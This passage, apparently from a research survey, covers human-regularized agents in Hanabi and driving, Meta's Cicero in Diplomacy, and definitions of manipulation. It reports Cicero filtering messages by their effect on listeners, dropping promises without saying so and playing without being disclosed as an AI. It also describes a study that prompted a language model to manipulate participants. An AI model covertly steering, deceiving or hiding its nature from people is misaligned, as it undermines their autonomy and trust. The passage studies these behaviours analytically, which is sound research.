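| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The two agents did about equally well. Over all 56 games, piKL3's teams scored 25 more points than the other agent's, and 20 of those came from a single game with a newcomer. The researchers conclude that both agents outperformed human experts as partners for strangers. Both agents did have higher averages than the experts, but piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is about 1.4 times its standard error if the games are treated as independent. Since the same people played with every partner, comparing each person's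 scores across partners might be more precise.

Experts did best when playing with other experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because experts quickly recognize the few well-known sets of conventions they share, and because the agents' training games include fewer experts. An agent that stays close to human play follows the people in its training games, so it can still be a poor match for others.

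### Hanabi with experts

The researchers suspected that piKL3's advantage would be clearer with strong players, so they had experts play up to 20 games each, alternating between piKL3 and the unregularized agent. The experts knew which agent they had and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 ± 0.59 over 111 games with the unregularized agent (p = 0.097). They reached a perfect score in 32 percent of games with piKL3 and 23 percent with the other agent (p = 0.058).

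Hu and colleagues overstate these results when they call them strongly suggestive. The published averages and standard errors give these p-values only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that piKL3 is the worse agent. A two-sided test would give about 0.19 for the scores and 0.11 for the perfect games. The games are also not independent, because each expert played many of them and could get used to both agents.

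Even a clear difference would not have shown that the penalty caused it, because piKL3 also had better human models to train with and, unlike the other agent, could search during play. The researchers lacked the budget to test versions of piKL3 with one component removed. Search alone might explain the gain, since avoiding a few lost games raises the average considerably.

In both games, agents that learned to respond to human play did well with people whether or not training penalized them for departing from it. The regularized agent had the higher average score in each game, but by less than one and a half standard errors, so these experiments do not clearly show that the penalty helps.

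### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The Hanabi challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues set up in 2025 compares methods by their scores with human proxies, which are themselves human-regularized agents. The researchers first trained clones on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They then continued training each clone by self-play, minimizing

(1 − λ) × L + λ × KL(clone ‖ proxy),

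where L is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more. This training nearly eliminated lost games: the two-player proxies lose all their lives in at most 0.1 percent of games with themselves. Without the penalty, the same training produced policies that were weak, incompatible with human play or both.

Besides the 1,858 two-player games, the researchers released 1,221 three-player games. They kept the dataset small to encourage methods that need little data. After playing with the proxies, entrants can also try to predict the actions in unseen human games. The prediction error in the table is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave the action the person took.

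| Agent | Two-player score | Prediction error, two players | Three-player score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty toward a clone | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 | – | 14.62 |
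| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | – | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| Proxies with themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 |

In the two-player game, agents that resembled people did not necessarily play well with their proxies. The clone predicted human moves better than any other entrant but had the lowest score. The best response to a clone predicted human moves very badly, partly because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes, yet it scored 19.41. Human-regularized self-play predicted almost as well as the clone but beat ordinary self-play by fewer than 3 points. The researchers had built their strong proxies with the same basic method, so the problem was probably the clone used as the anchor. That clone averaged 2 points, so penalizing the agent for departing from it kept the agent close to a bad player, and fewer than 2,000 games were too few to train a better clone.

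DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model from early 2025, received no training in Hanabi. The researchers described the position to it in words and, in a second version, also explained the conventions that players on hanab.live use. With the explanation, its two-player score nearly doubled, but it still lost at least half of those games. In three-player games it had the highest score of any entrant with or without the explanation, but it played only 100 games, so its 0.6-point lead over human-regularized self-play is weak evidence that it plays better. More recent language models are much more capable and might do considerably better.

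### Anchors from instructions

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, derived an anchor policy from a sentence in plain English instead of from recorded games. A person describes how the agent should play, and a language model estimates how well each action fits that description. These estimates replace the clone τ in the rule from piKL3's second step, Q(a) + λ ln τ(a).

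They first tried this in a small game with five balls, some worth a point and the others worth minus one. Alice sees the values and calls out a number, and Bob takes a ball or quits. A ball that Bob has taken goes back on the table with a negative value. Ordinary learning finds codes that score perfectly but are arbitrary, such as one where "three" tells Bob to take the fifth ball. Anchored to the instruction to select the same number as his partner, Bob learned the natural rule in all ten training runs. From the game's score, he also learned to quit when Alice repeated a number, which the instruction didn't mention.

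For Hanabi, the researchers wrote one instruction telling the agent to treat color hints as the signal to play a card, and another telling it to use rank hints instead. The language model output yes or no for whether the agent should take a given action after each type of hint or move by its partner. The resulting policy was very crude, because the model had no information about the rules or the cards on the table. It was still enough to produce two agents that followed their instructions. When each played with a copy of itself, they averaged about 23.8 and 23.9 points, as much as an agent without an anchor.

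Ten people then each played three games: one with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, people did not see the instruction | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, people saw the instruction | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

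The anchor alone did not help. People did better only once they knew the convention, even though human players use both color-hint and rank-hint conventions. The result also differs from zero-shot coordination, because reading the instruction amounts to a prior agreement. Hu and Sadigh did not give anyone a description of the ordinary agent's habits, so any accurate description might have helped. But an instructed agent is easier to describe, because its designers choose the convention before training.

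### Driving

There are many ways to reach a destination without crashing, so driving agents can also develop habits that people don't share. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of recorded driving and used it as the anchor for self-play. Their agents earned a point for reaching a destination and nothing otherwise, and the trip ended if they collided or left the road. The researchers compared the agents in 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, first with copies of themselves and then as the only controlled car among replayed human traffic.

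| Agent | Collisions with copies | Collisions in human traffic | Left the road in human traffic | Reached the goal in human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |

Ordinary self-play agents collided three times as often in human traffic as in traffic made up of their own copies. The penalty roughly halved collisions in human traffic. In videos, the regularized agents kept more distance from other cars and seemed to anticipate them better. But they left the road somewhat more often than ordinary self-play agents. The recorded steering data was noisy, and replaying it sent cars off the road more than 12 percent of the time. The regularized agents learned to ignore most of these errors but still copied some.

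The direction of the penalty may have made it easier for the agents to depart from the data. As with the Hanabi proxies, the researchers used KL(τ ‖ π) instead of piKL's KL(π ‖ τ). If an agent gave half its probability to an action people never take and otherwise copied them exactly, its divergence would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats under KL(τ ‖ π) but infinite under KL(π ‖ τ).

Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the method in 2026 with a much faster simulator, which let them train on 20 billion simulated steps instead of 140 million and vary the amount of human data. Adding ten minutes of human driving data lowered the at-fault collision rate from 2.1 to 1.4 percent but raised the overall collision rate. With 30 minutes, both rates were lower than with no human data. Increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours made no clear difference to at-fault collisions.

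The human data also changed how the agents drove in ways that collision rates do not measure. Training favors early rewards over late ones, so unregularized agents rushed, averaging 38 time steps per trip, compared with 64 for regularized agents. People don't try to arrive as fast as possible, so regularizing toward their driving added a restraint missing from the reward. When unregularized agents caused a collision, the impact changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for regularized agents. Serious injury becomes much more likely with a speed change that large.

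Closer imitation did not always make driving safer. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving scored higher than the regularized agents on a standard measure of realism (0.755 against 0.725), but its at-fault collision rate was 1.6 percent, more than twice theirs. The regularized agents' rate rose to 2.1 to 2.8 percent in the 200 hardest scenes. Neither driving study included live human drivers, who might brake for an agent that cuts in or learn to take advantage of one that always yields.

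## Cicero: human-regularized planning combined with dialogue

Diplodocus could communicate only through its moves. In November 2022, largely the same team at Meta presented Cicero, which plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates in written English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes the system, and the paper's supplement (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

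According to an analysis in Communications of the ACM, what a player should do depends on what the others will do. That depends on what they expect of the player, and the player can change their expectations by talking. Cicero handles this circularity by first forecasting the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then choosing its own move, and then writing messages that fit that move. It updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the last move it chose.

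The team had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Players could talk in 40,408 of these games and exchanged 12,901,662 messages, about 320 per game. Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained first on internet text and then on these conversations. During training, the model's input also included each sender's skill rating, from 1 to 5. During play, Cicero always sets this rating to 5 so that the model writes like roughly the best fifth of players.

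### Forecasting the other players

In one position from the paper, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would benefit from ending. It has just offered England a truce, and its next move depends on the reply.

Cicero's anchor policy is a clone that predicts the orders of all seven players from the board, the recent moves and Cicero's own conversations. If England promises to withdraw, the anchor policy gives withdrawal a higher probability. For each player, Cicero then draws candidate actions from the anchor policy and from a policy trained by self-play, which also finds good moves that people tend to miss. It plans with the 35 candidates to which the anchor policy gives the highest probability.

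Such a clone is easy to fool. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the clone was 94 percent sure that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship it to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the clone now gave Belgium a probability of 85 percent. People rarely send such thanks unless there is an agreement, so the clone had learned to treat the thanks as proof of one. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) describes how a player could use the same trick to talk a pure clone into moving a unit out of Paris, even if that was a clear blunder. Planning with piKL corrects this weakness by lowering the probability of actions that would lose a player points.

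Conversations are private, so a forecast of France's move must not depend on what Italy has told Austria. Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL separately for each of the other six players. Each run involves only Cicero and that player, bases their anchor policies on the conversation they share, and takes the other five players' moves from the self-play policy. In each of 256 rounds, the program draws a λ for both players from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. The lowest value represents a player who will break an agreement for a small gain, and the highest represents one who does what the conversation suggests. Cicero predicts that a player will break a promise when that player would gain enough from doing so, and it has no separate lie detector during play.

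Forecasting the six other players' moves separately misses any coordination among them. Suppose Germany will support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero cannot tell which. If each country chooses either place half the time, independent forecasts make their orders match only half the time. Cicero therefore draws 1,000 combinations of moves and gives more weight to those that the self-play policy produces more often than independent choices would. If that policy makes the orders match 90 percent of the time, each matching combination gets a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and each mismatch gets 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the orders match 90 percent of the time after weighting.

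### Choosing a move

Cicero then plays the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is its expected score against the combined forecast and τ is the anchor policy. This is piKL's objective for an agent that has to settle on a single action, since a policy that always takes action a has a KL divergence of ln(1/τ(a)) from the anchor policy. Settling on one action also gives Cicero a definite plan to talk about.

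The anchor policy takes the conversation into account, so the penalty also discourages Cicero from breaking its promises, but only weakly. Suppose Cicero has promised to hold its position, and this makes holding 100 times as likely as attacking under the anchor policy. Cicero will still attack if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.003 × ln 100 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, about a tenth of an equal share. Even so, its λ of 0.003 is 30 times the value Diplodocus used for most of its own moves.

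In the French example, a friendly reply led Cicero to forecast an 85 percent chance that England would withdraw. Cicero pulled back its own fleet as agreed and began to move its armies away from the coast. After a hostile reply, it forecast about a 90 percent chance of an attack, kept its armies on the coast and attacked Edinburgh. In a third version, England offered to withdraw if Cicero moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulled back the fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

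### From the plan to a message

The dialogue model receives an intent, which consists of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's part is the move it has just chosen. For the listener's part, the program picks the plausible action that gives Cicero the highest expected score. An action counts as plausible if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in the piKL forecast and in a model of what people would talk about at this point. The intent also includes moves for the next turn, which come from a model that imitates people and involve no planning.

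Changing the intent changes the message Cicero writes. In one position, Cicero, playing England, asked France for support when the intent was to take Belgium, and offered support when the intent was to let France have Belgium. Two Diplomacy experts from the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them.

| Information given to the model | Message fits the board | Message fits the plan | Notably high quality |
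|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversations and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversations, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Even with intents, about one message in 14 did not fit the plan, so Cicero filters messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, together rejected 53 percent of the messages the model generated in games with people. Simpler rules remove insults, repetitions and remarks about subjects Cicero has no information on, such as earlier games or the player's internet connection.

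Another filter checks whether a message fits Cicero's planned move. It computes how likely that move looks before and after the message, and rejects the message if the probability falls by more than a small threshold. On 1,013 messages from earlier games, it rejected 65 percent of the 20 that contradicted the plan and 24 percent of the others. The first figure is a rough estimate because it rests on so few messages. A message that avoids the subject of the planned move can pass, because it doesn't make the move look less likely.

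### Self-play with a joint anchor policy

This planning depends on estimates of how good a position is for each player. The human records contain only about 100,000 final results, too few for accurate estimates, so the team obtained the estimates from self-play with a penalty for departing from a fixed anchor policy, as it had for Diplodocus.

Simulating conversations in millions of positions would have taken too much computation, so the training games had no messages. But agreements still affect players' orders. If two players have arranged an attack, one orders the attack and the other orders matching support. The team trained a clone to predict all seven players' orders together, so it could learn these patterns without seeing the conversations behind them. With a separate anchor policy for each player, self-play would have treated the orders as independent and lost the patterns.

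Write a for a combination of orders by all seven players, and aᵢ for player i's part of it. The policy during self-play is roughly

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ), with λ = 0.03,

where τ is the joint anchor policy, Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's expected score after its own orders, and the sum runs over the players. A combination becomes likely if people often play it and if each player's orders are good for that player. With 35 actions per player there are 35⁷ ≈ 64 billion combinations, so the program works with samples and moves its network a small step toward the result each time.

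Brown and colleagues tested the resulting estimates by placing one agent among six clones whose moves were coordinated. The agent scored 55 percent with these estimates and 47 percent with estimates from Diplodocus's training method. When the other players were programs that searched for moves independently, the agent scored 22 percent with the new estimates and 26 percent with Diplodocus's. The new estimates are therefore useful when the other players talk to each other, but somewhat misleading when they don't.

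The training games had no messages, so reinforcement learning never rewarded Cicero for writing messages that influenced other players. The dialogue model learned only by imitating people, and Cicero selects messages for their effect only during play.

### Honesty as a design choice

To train the dialogue model, the team had to label every message in the human records with an intent. Using the moves the two players actually made as labels would have trained the model to imitate false promises. Suppose a player writes "I'll stay out of Galicia" and then attacks it. If this message were labeled with the attack, the model would learn to write the same false promise whenever Cicero planned to attack Galicia.

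The team instead labeled each message with the moves it implies. A separate model read the conversation up to that message, followed by two invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered those orders, and predicted the moves. To make this model take messages at face value, the researchers trained it only on turns in which the players seemed truthful. They estimated how likely the next turn was to start with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" and removed the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores.

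A basic model predicted the right moves 77 percent of the time on 194 messages the researchers had labeled by hand. Other improvements, including the invented confirmations, raised this to 93 percent, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97 percent. The method probably misses lies that rarely provoke complaints. The team chose the 5 percent cutoff, so it doesn't measure how often people lie.

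During play, the dialogue model always receives the move that Cicero currently plans to make. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this makes Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible, but they also report two problems. Cicero may reveal an attack to its victim, and a hostile plan can be an unusual input for the dialogue model, because people seldom announce their attacks. The model was trained on few examples of messages to a player about to be attacked, so its messages in that situation are less reliable.

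Cicero therefore had to depart from human habit to be honest. Suppose people who are about to attack a neighbor admit it in 2 percent of their messages to that neighbor. An agent that always admitted it would have a KL divergence of ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats from human messages, while one that reassured its victims as often as people do would have none. Penalizing this divergence would push the agent toward reassuring its victims. Cicero's penalty covers only moves, and its messages are more honest than people's because the team changed how the model connects words with plans.

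In VICE's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the Cicero team, said that the language model had to overcome the lying in its training data before it could play well. He said that Cicero did better when it told the truth, even when it openly told a player that it was attacking. It learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. The Cicero paper reports no experiment comparing honest and lying versions, so this is the impression of an expert who watched many games and who dislikes lying as a strategy.

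The developers make a fairly narrow claim about Cicero's honesty. In an online Q&A in December 2022, the team wrote as MetaAI_Official that Cicero does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents but may change its mind and not follow through. A message that was true when Cicero sent it can therefore become false a minute later, and nothing in the system makes Cicero tell the other player. Bakhtin and colleagues call its dialogue "largely honest and helpful", but *We need to talk about Cicero* recounts how other researchers later disputed even that.

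### Selecting messages by their effect

The team dealt with the risk of revealing attacks by adding a value filter. The program first generates eight candidate messages. For each one, it does the following:

1. It adds the message to the conversation and computes a new anchor policy.
2. It runs piKL again to forecast how the listener would act after reading the message.
3. It computes Cicero's expected score if Cicero makes its planned move and the listener acts as forecast.

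If the best and worst messages' scores differ by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the program drops the three lowest-scoring messages and picks one of the other five at random. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15 percent of the time.

Suppose Cicero plans an attack that is worth 0.30 if the neighbor leaves the border open and 0.20 if the neighbor guards it. After a message unrelated to the attack, the neighbor guards the border with probability 20 percent, so the attack is worth 0.28. After a message that hints at the attack, the probability rises to 70 percent and the value falls to 0.23. The filter will probably remove the second message. Cicero's planned move is the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes only from how the neighbor responds to the message.

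The filter therefore selects messages by their effect on other players. Brown and colleagues describe it as choosing messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". It does not check whether the change is also good for the listener, so a message that keeps the listener unaware of an attack may score as well as a mutually useful proposal.

This selection is fairly mild. Keeping five messages out of eight can make any particular message at most 8/5 = 1.6 times as likely as before. Always sending the highest-scoring message could make a message up to eight times as likely. The team chose the milder version to avoid the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 positions, and when they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62 percent of the time.

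The filter also covers only a limited horizon. Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game. Cicero estimates future scores from the board alone, so if the units are in the same places, it assigns the same value to a position whether England trusts it or feels betrayed.

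This counts against the idea that Cicero planned to win a player's trust in order to betray that player several turns later. Meta AI suggested otherwise when it announced that Cicero could foresee needing a particular player's support later in the game and work to win them over. Cicero does discuss long-term alliances, but it learned to do so by imitating people, and its planner does not calculate the value of the resulting goodwill.

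The same limit also removes a reason for Cicero to be honest. A person considering breaking a promise has to weigh the immediate gain against the loss of an ally. Cicero's planner includes the gain but not the loss of trust, except for whatever the small penalty for departing from the anchor policy captures. Adam Lerer, one of the developers, gave this as a reason for abandoning deception. According to a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Cicero was not good at judging how much a particular lie would hurt later cooperation.

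### Results with people

From August 19 to October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Each negotiation lasted five minutes. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents.

Cicero ranked tenth of all 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 46 participants who played more than once, it came fourth, hence the claim that it was in the top 10 percent. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35 percent over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Cicero was therefore a strong player in fast games, but longer negotiations would probably have been harder for it.

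It's unclear from the scores how much the dialogue contributed. Diplodocus-High had averaged 27 percent without any messages, though against different people. A better measure is how often support orders to or from Cicero matched the other player's actual move. This happened 2.6 times per game with Cicero's final orders. It would have happened 2.1 times with the orders Cicero had planned before anyone spoke, and 1.6 times with those Diplodocus-High would have given in the same positions. Dialogue therefore improved Cicero's coordination, but the human players in these games still coordinated better with each other, averaging 3.5. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that in later games with people, Cicero won mainly through strategy.

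Brown and colleagues also ran simulated games in which one agent played with six copies of another. The imitation agent in the table copies human moves and messages without planning.

| Single agent | Score among six imitation agents | Score among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
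| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Among the imitation agents, the number of messages mattered far more than their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well, and the imitation agents had learned to respond to the messages alone. An agent could exploit them just by sending many messages. Six Ciceros hardly reacted to the extra messages, because their planning also considers the value of each move. The high scores in the first column therefore measure a weakness of the imitation agents and are poor evidence of how well Cicero persuades people.

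### Disclosure and manipulation

The 82 opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of games include AI agents, but nobody told the players which league games included Cicero, and they could not see each other's usernames during a game. People in the Diplodocus tournament, by contrast, had known that one player was a program.

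Brown and colleagues say they didn't tell the players that Cicero was an AI because they wanted to find out whether it could pass as human, and because they expected disclosure to make the test unfair. People behave differently toward programs, and in the team's earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. After the league ended, the researchers informed everyone who had played with Cicero, asked permission to publish their conversations, and offered them a way to contact the team.

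No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. One player mentioned afterwards that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's occasional contradictions attracted little attention because players were in a hurry and people sometimes make similar mistakes. The researchers do not report asking players directly, so some may have had suspicions they never mentioned. Players who knew a program might be present would also have had more reason to look for one.

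The supplement briefly discusses manipulation, citing earlier warnings that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people toward its own objective. The researchers say that in Cicero's case such manipulation is limited to plans in a board game, but that the same technology could help to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. They point to research on recognizing machine-written text and to a California law that requires bots to identify themselves in some commercial and political settings. They call for more research on such safeguards before anyone uses the technology in the real world.

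The discussion is mainly about people misusing an agent by giving it harmful goals. It does not mention that the value filter already selects messages for their effect on the listener, even though Cicero's goal of a high score in a board game is harmless.

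## Influence, persuasion, deception and manipulation told apart

Cicero's value filter selects messages by how the listener is likely to react, and a good Hanabi player chooses hints the same way. Few people would call these hints manipulative, so manipulation must involve more than choosing words for their effect.

### Four terms

Influence is the broadest of the four. An agent influences a person whenever its behavior changes what the person does, believes or prefers, whether or not anyone planned the change. For example, a car that brakes influences the driver behind it.

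Persuasion is influence that a person recognizes and accepts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from coercion, which the person recognizes but does not accept. Coercion leaves the person able to reason but with only one acceptable option. Other researchers use "persuasion" for any attempt to change a belief or action. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and calls the benign kind rational persuasion, which relies on facts and reasons that survive the person's scrutiny.

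Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Even a true sentence can deceive if the speaker expects the listener to draw a false conclusion from it.

Manipulation is the hardest to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, groups most accounts by whether they describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Taken literally, bypassing reason covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, since even the victim of a guilt trip deliberates. More plausible versions hold that manipulation uses a person's reasoning but corrupts it. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their own reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for a wrong reason. Trickery accounts focus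 on the victim's resulting mental state, which may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention fixed on something unimportant. On these accounts, deception is one kind of manipulation.

An influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Nagging and peer pressure are counterexamples, because the victim usually knows what is going on. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore recommends covertness as a proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no list of conditions covers every case of manipulation.

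A workable definition for games is that an agent manipulates a person when it chooses an action for its effect on them and the action works by making them respond less well to their own reasons. Alan Strudler's version of the hidden-influence account suggests testing whether the action would still work if the person knew why the agent chose it. This test misses open pressure, but it covers most of what an agent can do with moves and messages.

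### Incentive, intent and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues analyze manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They may not know its goal, how it makes decisions or even that a system is involved.

A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior raises its reward in training. Agents that play with people nearly always have an incentive to influence them, because the agents' reward depends on what the people do. But an agent may never discover a behavior that would raise its reward. It can also manipulate without an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative people in its training data.

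Intent is more controversial, since it is unclear whether a program has beliefs or wants anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues avoid the question by attributing intent to a system if one can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. They also cite a stricter definition by Ashton, in which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Cicero's value filter seems to meet these conditions. It predicts how each of several messages would affect the listener and compares how much those effects would help Cicero, and Cicero sees the listener's actual orders at the end of the turn. The definition is harder to apply to a network that learned by trial and error, because any forecasts it makes are hidden in its weights. Researchers could instead change how the partner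 responds and see whether the agent changes its behavior to keep its influence.

Some philosophers don't think manipulation requires a conscious intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about the means is enough. Michael Klenk proposes that a manipulator disregards whether the influence reveals good reasons to the other person.

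Klenk's proposal is easy to apply to trained agents, because their objective usually has no term for the quality of their partner's reasons. But the same is true of a Hanabi agent that gives only honest and useful hints. The missing term shows only that the objective doesn't prevent manipulation. To tell whether a particular action is manipulative, one still has to examine how it works.

People also disagree about whether manipulation has to cause harm. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish this outcome harm from process harm, the damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, which they consider part of every manipulation. Their distinction explains why it can seem wrong to trick someone for their own good. Measuring outcome harm also requires knowing what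 would have happened without the manipulation, because people's views and habits change even when nobody manipulates them.

In Diplomacy, harm to a player is little help in identifying manipulation, because any successful attack lowers the victim's score, whether the attacker lied, kept quiet or announced it in advance.

### Five cases

Suppose an Overcooked agent stands in a narrow passage to keep its partner from the onions and make them take on another task. Joseph Raz holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not change a person's options but corrupts how they decide. On his view, the agent is obstructing its partner, not manipulating them. Other philosophers also speak of manipulating a situation. In an example by Joel Rudinow, a man fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The officer takes him to a psychiatrist, who sees through the act but has to admit him under her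 hospital's rules. Like the psychiatrist, the blocked partner has fewer options but no false belief, and the blocking works even if they know the reason for it. The partner does have a false belief if the agent leaves and they still avoid the onions because they wrongly expect it to block them again.

An ordinary hint in Hanabi is a clear case of influence without manipulation. The agent gives it to change what the partner does, but the information is true, both players want the same result, and the rules make clear that hints are for guidance. The hint also works better if the partner knows why the agent gave it. A hint that worked only through a quirk the partner was unaware of would be a less clear case.

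The third case is a true message that an agent sends only to make an ally less wary. Suppose France is planning to attack Germany and truthfully tells Germany that the French fleet is about to move against England. If France expects Germany to conclude that France won't attack it, the message is deceptive even though it is true. If the message only draws Germany's attention away from the border, Germany may not form any false belief, but the message would still be manipulation under trickery accounts. In both cases, the message would stop working if Germany knew why France sent it.

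A filter for false statements would let this message through. Researchers couldn't classify the message from the transcript alone either, because France might send the same sentence to arrange a joint attack on England. They would need to know which effects raised the message's score when the program selected it.

An agent that makes a sincere promise and later drops it has not lied, because it planned to keep the promise when it sent the message. But staying silent after the plan changes can become deceptive if the agent exploits the other player's continued trust. The promise itself may also mislead. If an agent drops 30 percent of its promises and its partners assume it drops 5 percent, they will trust each promise too much. An agent whose planner does not track this gap would not be lying, though Baron might call it reckless, and the result for the partner can be the same as if it had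 lied.

A bluff is deception by definition, since the bluffer wants the opponent to believe something false. But players who accept rules that allow lying have agreed to be deceived, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions trickery in games as a kind of manipulation that may not be wrong at all. Whether an act is deceptive and whether it is wrong are separate questions. In poker, occasional bluffing can work even against opponents who know that a player does it, provided they don't know which bets are bluffs. But what players have agreed to depends on what they know about the game. Cicero's opponents knew that other players might lie to them, but they didn't know that one of those players was a program.

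### Measuring manipulation in conversation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either talked with the model for at least five turns or read information cards, and both favored one side. Afterwards they rated their belief again and could back it with a commitment in principle and with money.

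The model always had a hidden goal. For some participants the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and for others they told it not to deceive or invent information. They measured its propensity to manipulate by counting the tactics in its messages, and its efficacy by changes in people's beliefs and behavior. The model was able to change both beliefs and behavior. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in its summary that models were most manipulative when explicitly told to be. But how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was.

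The efficacy measure cannot show whether a person changed their mind because of a good argument, a trick or both, a limitation Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge by calling it "persuasive efficacy". The same problem affects any study that measures only the change in belief, such as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns people about manipulative tactics. The paper defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them. This definition would include an attack on an unsuspecting ally, but also something many people would consider harmless, such as steering a cook toward tomatoes without mentioning that tomato soup earns the whole team more points.

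### Learning to steer cooks from recorded games

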